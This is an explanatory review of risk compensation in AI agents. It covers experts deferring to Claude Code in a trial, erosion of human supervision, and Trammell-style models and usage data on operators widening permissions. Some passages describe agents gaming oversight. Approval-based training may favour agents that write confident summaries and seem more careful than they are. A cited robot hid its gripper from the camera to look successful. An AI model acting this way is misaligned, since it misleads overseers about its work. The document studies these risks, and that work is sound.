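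Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that when experts hand work to an agent, the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

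Each participant worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme raised farms' productivity and then recommend expanding or ending it. They also faced four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

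Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions about method, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those who had already chosen an option before the agent disagreed with them switched 60% of the time.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect (17 points) that wasn't statistically significant. But the agent seems to have influenced the outcome through the earlier steps. Its four assigned positions on method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

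Afterwards, participants could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned it. A manager reading those justifications would have little idea how much of the analysis the agent had decided.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds details that help explain the result. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one. On 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many may have had no view for the agent to override. Participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and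 the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

Agents normally have no instructions to take sides, but they still have leanings. When the researchers ran the agent without such instructions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. People working with the same model would tend to get the same leanings.

The trial is good evidence that a person's sign-off can be much less independent than it looks. It is weaker evidence of harm, because both options were defensible and following the agent wasn't a mistake. The work was also better with the agent. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The researchers didn't compare a more reliable agent with a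 less reliable one, so the trial can't show whether people defer more as agents improve.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of people checking agents' work. Participants missed small errors that had a large effect when they used a standard display, which listed the agent's steps along with summaries. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. If operators grant access partly based on their confidence, an interface like this could lead them to widen permissions without making them better at catching mistakes.

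### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision needs. It applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and adds some newer evidence. Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so people fall back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Supervisors also do less of the work themselves, so they get less practice at the skills needed to spot mistakes.

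Mitchell and colleagues suggest that training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident, easy-to-skim summaries, which then get even less scrutiny. They have not measured this loop and present it only as a possibility. If it occurs, an agent could seem more careful than it is, and operators would be responding to an improvement that is only partly real.

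Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference between judging a result and authorising an action is real, but the evidence that people won't adapt is thin. It includes developers' own accounts of losing focus and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, but neither follows people supervising agents over several years.

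Others say better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that people need attention to use them, and that an explanation can increase trust in an agent that doesn't deserve it. The interface that raised confidence without raising accuracy supports their reply. They also want firms to reorganise the work, for instance by giving supervisors breaks and moving them between tasks.

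The most important objection for risk compensation is that alignment, meaning training AI systems to do what people want, will make close supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that safety rules currently require human oversight. They also argue that a system flexible enough to serve many users will sometimes fail them, and that training on people's preferences can't fix the problem if those people have stopped paying attention.

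That is a good answer to the claim that agents will soon need no supervision. It is less convincing against the more modest claim that agents' mistakes will become rarer faster than people get worse at catching them. Then supervision could deteriorate while total harm fell, and the paper reports no measurements that would rule this out.

### From less attention to wider access

All this evidence concerns how closely people watch automation and how well they catch its failures. It doesn't show whether they would give it more access. Parasuraman and colleagues counted the malfunctions that people missed, and Herdağdelen and colleagues measured whose choices ended up in the analysis.

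In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use "overreliance" both for accepting a system's output when it is wrong and for handing it a task when that is unwise, though a person can do one without the other. They also note that people rely on systems for reasons other than trust, such as saving time. An engineer might skim an agent's commands because of a deadline and still refuse to give it access to the live database.

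Inattention could lead engineers to widen or narrow an agent's permissions. Those who no longer read the approval prompts may see no reason to keep them, or may narrow the agent's access to compensate. But they can compensate only if they notice that they have stopped reading. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests, from a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, that people are often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

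### Why the two effects multiply

Exposure equals the number of consequential actions an agent takes multiplied by the share that get no effective check. Longer runs and wider access raise the number of consequential actions, while less attention from supervisors raises the unchecked share. If both rise, the increases multiply.

Suppose the firm's old agent took 20,000 consequential actions a month, and the engineers effectively checked half of them. One of the 10,000 unchecked actions went severely wrong and cost $100,000. The new agent halves the failure rate to one in 20,000. The table shows what happens if the engineers then check less, the agent runs for longer, or both.

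| Change after the new agent arrives | Actions a month | Share unchecked | Unchecked actions | Expected monthly loss | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 | $50,000 | none |
| Engineers check less | 20,000 | 70% | 14,000 | $70,000 | 40% |
| Agent runs longer | 30,000 | 50% | 15,000 | $75,000 | 50% |
| Both | 30,000 | 70% | 21,000 | $105,000 | 110% |

Separately, the two changes offset 40% and 50% of the safety gain. Together they offset 110%, more than the sum of 90%, because the extra 10,000 actions are also checked less carefully. Someone who studied only attention, or only permissions, would conclude that the firm was still safer than before. If the agent also gained access to more valuable data, and each failure cost a quarter more as a result, the expected loss would rise further, to about $131,000.

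Inattention alone can do only limited damage, because it can't remove more protection than checking provided. If the engineers checked none of the 20,000 actions and nothing else changed, the expected loss would return to $100,000, the same as with the old agent. If they had been catching only a fifth of the old agent's mistakes, the new agent without any checking would still be safer than the old agent with it. The damage from wider permissions has no such limit, since an operator can keep giving an agent more to do and more things it could damage.

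Wider permissions can also reduce the share of actions that people check, even if nobody becomes careless. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If the engineers in the example can properly check at most 10,000 actions a month, and the agent's longer runs raise the total from 20,000 to 30,000, the number of unchecked actions doubles from 10,000 to 20,000. This would cancel the benefit of halving the failure rate.

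## When would wider permissions cancel the benefit of a more careful agent?

Wider permissions are most likely to cancel the benefit when operators have restricted an agent out of caution and would gain a lot by letting it do more. Operators who have already granted all the access they find useful become safer when the agent becomes more careful. These conditions come from theory, mostly about the companies that build AI rather than the operators who use it, and none of the models below uses data on how people set permissions.

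### How far a sensible operator would go

In 2024, the economist Philip Trammell published a model of how far an AI lab would push its systems' capabilities as those systems became safer. An operator faces a similar choice about how much to permit an agent to do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats each kind of authority a firm gives an agent as a dial. Turning up the agent's right to act saves the firm review time, but more actions can then go wrong.

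Applied to operators, Trammell's model has three quantities:

- S is the agent's care.
- C is its permission scope, measured by value. One more unit of C is however much extra access makes the operator one unit better off, provided nothing goes wrong.
- k is how much better it is for the operator to have no agent than to suffer a severe incident.

The chance of no incident is exp(−C/S), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The chance is 1 when the scope C is zero, because an agent with no access can't cause an incident. It falls as the scope widens and rises as the agent's care S increases. If scope and care both double, the chance stays the same.

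Trammell counts the outcome after an incident as zero. An operator with no agent therefore has k, and an operator whose agent causes no incident has C + k. Multiplying that by the chance of getting it gives the operator's expected payoff:

expected payoff = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Widening the scope slightly raises the operator's potential gain by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of getting it by a proportion of 1/S. The operator benefits from widening the scope until these proportions are equal, at C = S − k. If S is less than k, the agent is too risky to use and the operator grants it no permissions.

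Suppose first that k is zero, so that having no agent is as bad as having an incident. The best choice is then C = S, and the chance of an incident is 63% however careful the agent is, so wider permissions fully offset the agent's extra care.

Most firms would much rather have no agent than lose their customer database, so k is normally above zero. If k = 1 and the agent's care is S = 2, the operator chooses permissions of C = 1 and faces a 39% chance of an incident. Doubling the agent's care to 4 would cut that chance to 22% if its permissions stayed the same. But the operator's best choice is now C = 3, which raises the chance to 53%. The wider permissions add 31 percentage points of risk, while the extra care alone would have removed 17, so the offset is about 180%.

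Because of k, the wider permissions more than cancel the benefit of the extra care. Doubling the agent's care halves the proportional risk of each extra unit of scope, so the operator widens permissions until C + k has doubled. Since k doesn't grow, C has to more than double, and in the example it triples.

Trammell compares safety work to an improvement in carrot farming, which makes carrots cheaper. People then buy more carrots and may buy fewer potatoes. Similarly, a more careful agent lets an operator grant more access at the same risk. Some operators will respond by granting so much more access that they end up less safe than before.

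In this model, some of the benefit of a more careful agent remains after permissions widen only if k is negative, meaning that the operator would rather suffer the incident than do without the agent. A firm that couldn't survive without agents might have that preference. With k = −1, doubling the agent's care from 2 to 4 lowers the incident chance from 78% to 71%.

These results hold whenever doubling the agent's care lets the operator double the scope at the same risk, even if the risk doesn't follow the exponential formula. Some improvements don't allow that wider scope. If a new agent is safer only at the routine jobs the old one was already doing, an operator who knows this has no reason to give it other jobs.

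Operators can also take time to widen permissions. In the example, the incident chance is 22% from the day the new agent arrives until the operator changes its permissions, so there is a period of extra safety even if the wider permissions later more than cancel the benefit.

### When there is nothing more worth granting

So far, the operator has always gained from granting more access. But an agent that tidies customer records may have no use for the payroll system. Suppose useful access runs out at C = 3 and k is still 1.

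| Agent's care (S) | Scope without a limit | Incident chance | Scope with a limit of 3 | Incident chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 6 | 5 | 57% | 3 | 39% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 3 | 26% |
| 20 | 19 | 61% | 3 | 14% |

The limit makes no difference until the agent's care, S, reaches 4. After that, the operator has no more permissions to grant, so any further increase in care lowers the risk. At S = 10, the incident chance is 26%, compared with 59% without the limit. But care has to triple, from S = 2 to S = 6, before the incident chance returns to its level of 39% at S = 2.

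Trammell sees the same pattern in the history of flying. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Making planes safe enough for ordinary passengers therefore increased the number of crashes. Once many people were flying, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, because passengers would gain almost nothing from a more reckless pilot.

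Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* reaches a similar conclusion using a model of competing AI companies by Robert Trager and colleagues. In the model, safety improvements always reduce risk when companies are already at a "performance boundary", beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. The announcement adds that this boundary may move if safer technology encourages people to invent more capable technology. For an operator, the limit on useful access would move if agents learned to do a new task, such as payroll.

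One reply to Trammell is that risk compensation happens only when people are holding back, and AI labs mostly aren't. If they are already going about as fast as they can, safety work can't speed them up much, so little of its benefit is lost. Trammell largely agreed about the labs of 2024 but expected this to change. If labs could build systems that offered enormous benefits along with large risks, they would have more reason to hold back, and would then hold back less as safety improved.

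Operators seem to vary a lot in how careful they are with agents. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build agents for software engineering, quotes a practitioner who said everyone knows that leaving out safeguards is dangerous, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". A team like that has few safeguards left to drop, so a more careful agent would probably make it safer. Firms that keep approval steps and test databases have more to drop, and some evidence suggests that operators often grant less autonomy than their agents could handle. Safety improvements may therefore help the least careful operators most, as Modeling Cooperation also concludes about AI companies.

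### When wider access makes incidents worse

Trammell's model treats every incident as equally bad, however much access the agent had. A simple extension, which is not part of his model, changes that. Drop k, and suppose an incident costs the operator L for every unit of scope. The expected payoff is then:

C × exp(−C/S) − L × C × (1 − exp(−C/S))

Writing x for C/S turns this into:

S × x × [(1 + L) × exp(−x) − L]

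S now only multiplies the whole expression, so the best value of x doesn't depend on how careful the agent is. If the agent becomes twice as careful, the operator doubles its scope. The chance of an incident stays the same, but each incident does twice the damage, so expected damage doubles.

If the loss from an incident equals the value of the access (L = 1), the best x is about 0.315 and the incident chance is 27% at both S = 2 and S = 4. As S rises from 2 to 4, the scope doubles from 0.63 to 1.26 and the expected damage doubles from 0.17 to 0.34. The offset is therefore full when measured by the number of incidents, but more than 300% when measured by total damage.

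Wider permissions needn't increase losses in proportion to the value they add. Letting an agent read public documentation is useful and nearly harmless, while giving it the password to the main database might add a lot of danger for a little convenience.

Backups can also lead operators to widen permissions, because they make an incident less harmful and so reduce k. In the original model with S = 2, halving k from 1 to 0.5 leads the operator to widen the scope from 1 to 1.5, which raises the incident chance from 39% to 53%. Because each incident does half the damage, the expected loss still falls by about a third. It would have halved if the permissions had stayed the same, so the wider permissions cancel only part of the backups' benefit.

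*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* suggests that when actions are easy to undo, developers may let an agent act on a less certain guess about what the user wants, so that it interrupts people less often. But some actions can't be reversed the way a database write can, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read.

### More harm without a bad choice

An operator who accepts more risk in return for more benefit isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the example with k = 1, the operator's payoff is 1 with no agent and 1.21 with the old one. With the new agent, it is 1.56 under the old permissions and 1.89 under the wider ones. With wider permissions, the operator has a higher chance of an incident than before but is better off by its own standards.

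An offset of 180% therefore shows that the operator used the agent's improvement to get more work done, then accepted some further risk to get even more. This doesn't make widening the permissions a bad choice unless there is some other reason, such as the operator having a mistaken belief about the agent or someone else bearing the losses.

### Misjudging the agent

Suppose again that the agent's care rises from 2 to 4, but the operator may misjudge the increase. The operator sets permissions based on its estimate of the agent's care, while the chance of an incident depends on the agent's actual care.

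| Care the operator believes in | Scope granted | Real incident chance | Real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (notices nothing) | 1 | 22% | 1.56 |
| 3 | 2 | 39% | 1.82 |
| 4 (correct) | 3 | 53% | 1.89 |
| 6 | 5 | 71% | 1.72 |
| 10 | 9 | 89% | 1.05 |

An operator who notices only half of the improvement ends up with the same 39% chance of an incident as before, so wider permissions can cancel the whole benefit even when the operator underestimates how careful the agent has become. An operator who believes the agent's care has risen to 10 is worse off than with the old agent, even though the new one is twice as careful.

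Whether wider permissions cancel the benefit of a more careful agent depends on how much the operator thinks the agent has improved. An operator who always believes agents are twice as careful as they are will take too much risk with every one, but Trammell shows that a constant error of this kind doesn't change whether an improvement raises or lowers the chance of an incident.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways work on AI safety could create a "false sense of security". A system may learn to look safe without being safe. In one case the paper cites, a robot trained to pick up objects learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Developers may also fix one danger and leave people thinking they have fixed others, much as the firm in the opening example assumed that an agent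 that was careful about deletions was careful in general. And some companies may do safety work mainly to improve their reputation, which Guest and colleagues call "safety-washing".

### Losses that fall on outsiders

An operator can judge the risk correctly and still harm other people. A self-interested developer won't release a very unsafe AI system, because a disaster would hurt the developer too. Releasing a very safe system is probably good for everyone. A system between these extremes can be safe enough for the developer to profit from but still too dangerous for society. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley" and describe it as a form of risk compensation.

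Trammell's model can show how wide the valley might be for an operator. Suppose an incident costs the firm 1 unit, as before, and its customers another 4, while the firm gets all the agent's benefits. The firm starts using the agent once S rises above 1, but until S reaches about 8, the firm and its customers would be better off in total without the agent. At S = 4, the firm gains 0.89 on average from the agent, and its customers lose 2.11.

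In this example, an improvement from 1 to 4 does more harm than good, even though the firm has judged the agent correctly and chosen well for itself. If the firm also had to bear the customers' losses, k would be 5, and the firm wouldn't use the agent until S was above 5.

Real firms bear some of the harm they cause. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that people will adjust their use of an AI system to match its safety and become more cautious as the stakes rise, partly because failures are so expensive. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders.

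But a plane crash is public and everyone knows who built the plane. If an agent leaks customers' details, the customers may never find out which firm was responsible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the risk of losing users' trust gives AI companies some reason to invest in safety, but it found no direct studies of how much they invest.

### Competition between firms

Competition gives firms another reason to use a safety gain to move faster. In the model that Modeling Cooperation describes, companies take more risk to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. The added risk can also outweigh the benefit, but only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is very unlikely in practice. Trammell's model also assumes that safety improvements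 help at every level, which is one reason to treat its result, that the added risk can outweigh the benefit, as a possibility rather than a forecast.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that faster racing between AI labs can cancel part of the benefit of better safety research. In its model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use to make their systems more capable. In the starting scenario they use half, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the chance would fall to 63%. Instead they speed up, and it falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan also tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the safety gain. The inputs are hypothetical, so these percentages are illustrations, not estimates.

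Gan's model also separates the effects of competition and harm to others. Each lab wants to win a commercial prize, and each ignores most of the danger its speed creates for its rivals. Removing the prize for speed cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Making each lab count all the danger it creates, but keeping the prize, cuts it to 33%. The two pressures strengthen each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger is freer to pursue the prize. Firms whose agents handle other people's data could face both pressures.

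If the labs don't compete and all follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they still speed up slightly when safety research becomes more productive, but their chance of catastrophe falls from 5.8% to 4.9%.

Competition can also make firms more careful. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models companies that buy access to the same AI model, such as travel agencies that use it to run customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the agency loses reputation or faces penalties. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits, while the company supplying the AI model may invest too little. The analysis is limited to ordinary errors and safety investment, so it doesn't cover catastrophes or permissions.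 Its result also depends on firms bearing the losses from their own accidents, and firms in the dangerous valley mostly don't bear those losses.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that risk disaster whenever their AI systems get ahead of what safety research can handle. Unlike in risk compensation, faster safety progress in this model makes the firms more likely to hold back together, perhaps because they lose less by pausing if safety will soon catch up. An operator might similarly wait to widen an agent's permissions if a much safer version is due next month.

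People in an actual race may respond less to danger than any of these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more straight away, but it raised the chance of a setback, up to a maximum that differed between groups. People chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%. In a further analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind.

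If operators behave like this, a rival's overnight runs could affect the permissions they grant more than any improvement in their own agent. But the participants were playing a short game in pairs, and managers who risk losing a real database might pay more attention to the danger.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, go further than Trammell and argue that making AI safer could be dangerous even without any miscalculation or race. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

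Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people shouldn't make AI safer. They offer it as a puzzle, since the conclusion seems wrong but each premise looks plausible. The argument is about superhuman AI, and it defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If an operator applied the climbing analogy to an agent, the height of the climb would be the agent's permission scope and the chalk would be its better judgment.

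Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and that safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. The premise is often reasonable for a firm that uses agents heavily. At the rate of 0.8 severe failures a month in the first worked example, the firm would be very unlikely to go a year without one.

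But a firm can have many failures, so their frequency matters as well as the severity of the first one. Suppose the old agent causes a $50,000 loss every month, and the new one, with wider permissions, causes a $200,000 loss once a year. The new agent's first failure is four times as bad, yet the firm's yearly losses drop from $600,000 to $200,000. Cappelen and colleagues argue that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too, but this overlooks the possibility of far fewer falls. Their argument is stronger when the first failure could be the last, as with human extinction.

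The second premise stops applying once the damage can't get any worse. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but think that AI in general may have no such maximum. The damage from a firm's agent usually has one, because the agent can't directly destroy more than it can reach. Some safety measures also reduce the damage when something goes wrong. Cappelen and colleagues accept that it might be a good idea to fix handles to the rock, which would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. An agent that makes a backup before every deletion is a bit like a climber with those handles.

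The third premise assumes that people respond to safety by taking greater risks, but whether operators do this is the question here. If they don't widen the agent's permissions, better judgment doesn't increase the harm it could do. Cappelen and colleagues exempt door locks and aircraft maintenance checklists from their argument because these don't obviously make anything more dangerous later. The same exemption applies to better judgment in an agent whose permissions stay fixed. A reader of Cappelen and colleagues objected that they had overlooked pausing AI development, a safety measure that would stop the danger from growing. Limits on access could do the same for an agent.

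The fourth premise is hard to dispute, but whether things get worse depends on the benefits as well as the harm. Cappelen and colleagues accept that checklists may have led to bigger planes and deadlier crashes, and that air travel is still worth it. They are much less willing to take that kind of risk with superhuman AI, because nobody can confidently predict its benefits. A firm deciding whether to give an agent access to its customer database has an easier problem. It can estimate the hours of work the agent would save and the cost of losing the data, although it may leave out the harm to its customers.

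## Do operators widen permissions because agents have become more careful?

Operators have given AI agents much more freedom since late 2025, and some say that growing trust is one reason. But nobody has shown that they are responding specifically to agents becoming more careful. Over the same months, agents also became more capable, users gained experience and grew tired of approval prompts, and vendors changed their default settings. Usage records can't separate these causes, and most studies that ask people for their reasons don't observe what they do.

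### How much freedom operators give

The most detailed records are in Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026, which covers millions of interactions with its models. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions on full auto-approve, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions behind them. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks that with experience, people stop approving each action and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action can refuse one and has little need to interrupt.

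Still, interruptions may replace only a small part of the protection that approval offers. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption can also come too late, since stopping an agent after it has deleted a customer table doesn't restore it.

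Users' settings files show a similar pattern. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Many of these rules hardly restrict anything, since 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had bypassed prompts altogether or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

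Some of that growth may be accumulation, because a rule stays in the settings file until the user deletes it, and the 62% includes anyone who has ever silenced these prompts. Both figures would rise as people kept using the product, even if their habits never changed. The 25% is a better guide to current behaviour because it counts sessions.

Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, shows a similar pattern. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, analysed one week of command-line sessions. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests, so they turned down about one in 220 of all tool calls. In 13.4% of sessions, Kiro was set from the start to use every tool without asking.

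Some agents are also working for longer stretches. In Anthropic's February study, the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so the growth was mostly among a few very ambitious uses.

More people are giving large tasks to Codex, OpenAI's agent. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task that a sample of individual users gave Codex. The share of users who sent at least one task estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These figures don't include permission settings, so they don't show how many actions went ahead without a check.

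Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*, a survey of technology workers published in May 2026, found that agent use had risen from 31% to 59% in a year, but that 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. This is compatible with the Claude Code figures, because a person can turn off the prompts for shell commands and still watch the screen.

Most of what agents do also seems fairly harmless. When Anthropic examined almost a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard. But 0.8% of a million calls is about 8,000 actions, and at the same percentage, that number would grow as agents did more work. Supervision also seemed to decrease on harder tasks, with a person apparently involved in 87% of tool calls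 on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude made these judgments from the context of each call, and when Anthropic checked them by hand, it found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence comes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

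Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The longest Claude Code turns at the time lasted about 42 minutes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, as Anthropic acknowledges, because METR measures how long a task would take a human rather than how long the model runs, and its tests have no real-world consequences.

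If there is an overhang, operators are giving agents less freedom than they could handle, and might grant more to a more careful agent. But they would also have a reason to widen permissions when the agent hasn't improved. For example, a user may discover in March that the agent could have managed much longer jobs since December, and widen its permissions. If a new version comes out the same week, the change will look like a response to it.

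The overhang is also a gap in capability rather than safety. An agent that completes five-hour tasks half the time fails the other half, and its success rate doesn't show whether those failures are harmless. The agent could be able to work alone overnight and still put a live customer database at risk.

### Did permissions widen when new models came out?

The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases rather than jumping with each one, which suggests that operators did not respond quickly to each better model. Anthropic proposes several causes, including growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

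The smooth growth is evidence against a quick response but not against a slow one. In the opening example, the engineers watched the new agent for a few weeks before they dropped the approval step. If thousands of users did this at different speeds, the average would change smoothly even though each was responding to the new model.

Turn length is also a poor measure of permissions. A better model may finish the same work sooner, which could hide the effect of wider access. Turn length also depends on who uses the product and for what work. Anthropic's main explanations for the decline in the longest turns after mid-January are that the number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February, and that people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Other changes in users or their work may have helped lengthen the longest turns in the autumn.

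The auto-approve rate would be a better measure, but Anthropic reports it by the user's experience, not by date or model. Everyone in that analysis had signed up after 19 September 2025, so a person who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day and had used Claude Code through several model releases. They may have turned on auto-approve because they knew the tool better or because the models had improved. These heavy users might also have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start, whereas the figure for new users includes many people who never reached 750 sessions.

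A new model is usually more capable as well as more careful, so even a sudden widening of permissions on release day wouldn't show that operators were responding to the greater care. They might let the model run longer simply because it can finish longer jobs.

### Experience, workplace and fatigue

People give agents different amounts of work even when the agents are equally good. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had a model rate how well each user understood the task. An expert's instruction typically set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. The relationship held after controlling for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Each step up the five-step expertise scale went with 9% more actions.

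This shows that users' knowledge can increase how much an agent does between instructions, even if the agent itself doesn't change. Experts don't necessarily trust the agent more. They may just give precise instructions that keep it working for longer, and they are probably better at spotting its mistakes.

The work agents do also changed. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. An agent that deploys software can affect systems customers are using, so this shift could increase the possible loss from a mistake even among users who never change their permission settings.

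The workplace makes a large difference too. Johnston and colleagues point out that people with the same model use it in different ways, so the model's capability can't be all that matters. In one week in June 2026, 28.6% of the OpenAI employees using Codex at some point ran five or more agents at once, whereas about two-thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time. OpenAI's employees have no usage limits, plenty of encouragement and colleagues who can show them what works.

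In late-adopting functions at OpenAI, such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of AI-generated text rose from about 20% in early April 2026 to about 75% within a month, with ChatGPT producing the rest. Staff had training sessions and regular feedback at the time, as part of a company-wide campaign to get people using Codex. The tools were improving too, but the campaign explains such a fast change at least as well as a sudden improvement in the agent's judgment does.

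Giri and Raina blame approval fatigue for wider permissions in Kiro. They say many users switched on the setting that trusts every tool after seeing enough prompts. One user they quote complained that constant approvals kill "momentum", and another was "really tired of approving every single request". Neither complaint mentions the agent becoming more reliable. Giri and Raina were launching a feature that reduces the number of prompts, so they had a reason to pick quotes about fatigue, but their account fits the 97.1% approval rate.

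Default settings also affect these figures. At the time of Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked new users to approve each action by default. Most changes they could make would therefore increase the agent's autonomy, and Anthropic accepts that part of the rise in auto-approve may come from people adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had.

Defaults will also make later data harder to interpret. Claude Code switched to automatic review by default in August 2026, and in October Anthropic said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. A user who does nothing now gets fewer approval prompts, so a fall in prompts is weak evidence of what that user thinks of the agent.

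### How people respond to an agent's mistakes

The user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* comes closest to testing whether people narrow an agent's permissions when it makes mistakes. The researchers recruited 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant, which needed their data for jobs such as booking a flight. For each piece of data, participants could tell the assistant to always share it, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it. In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

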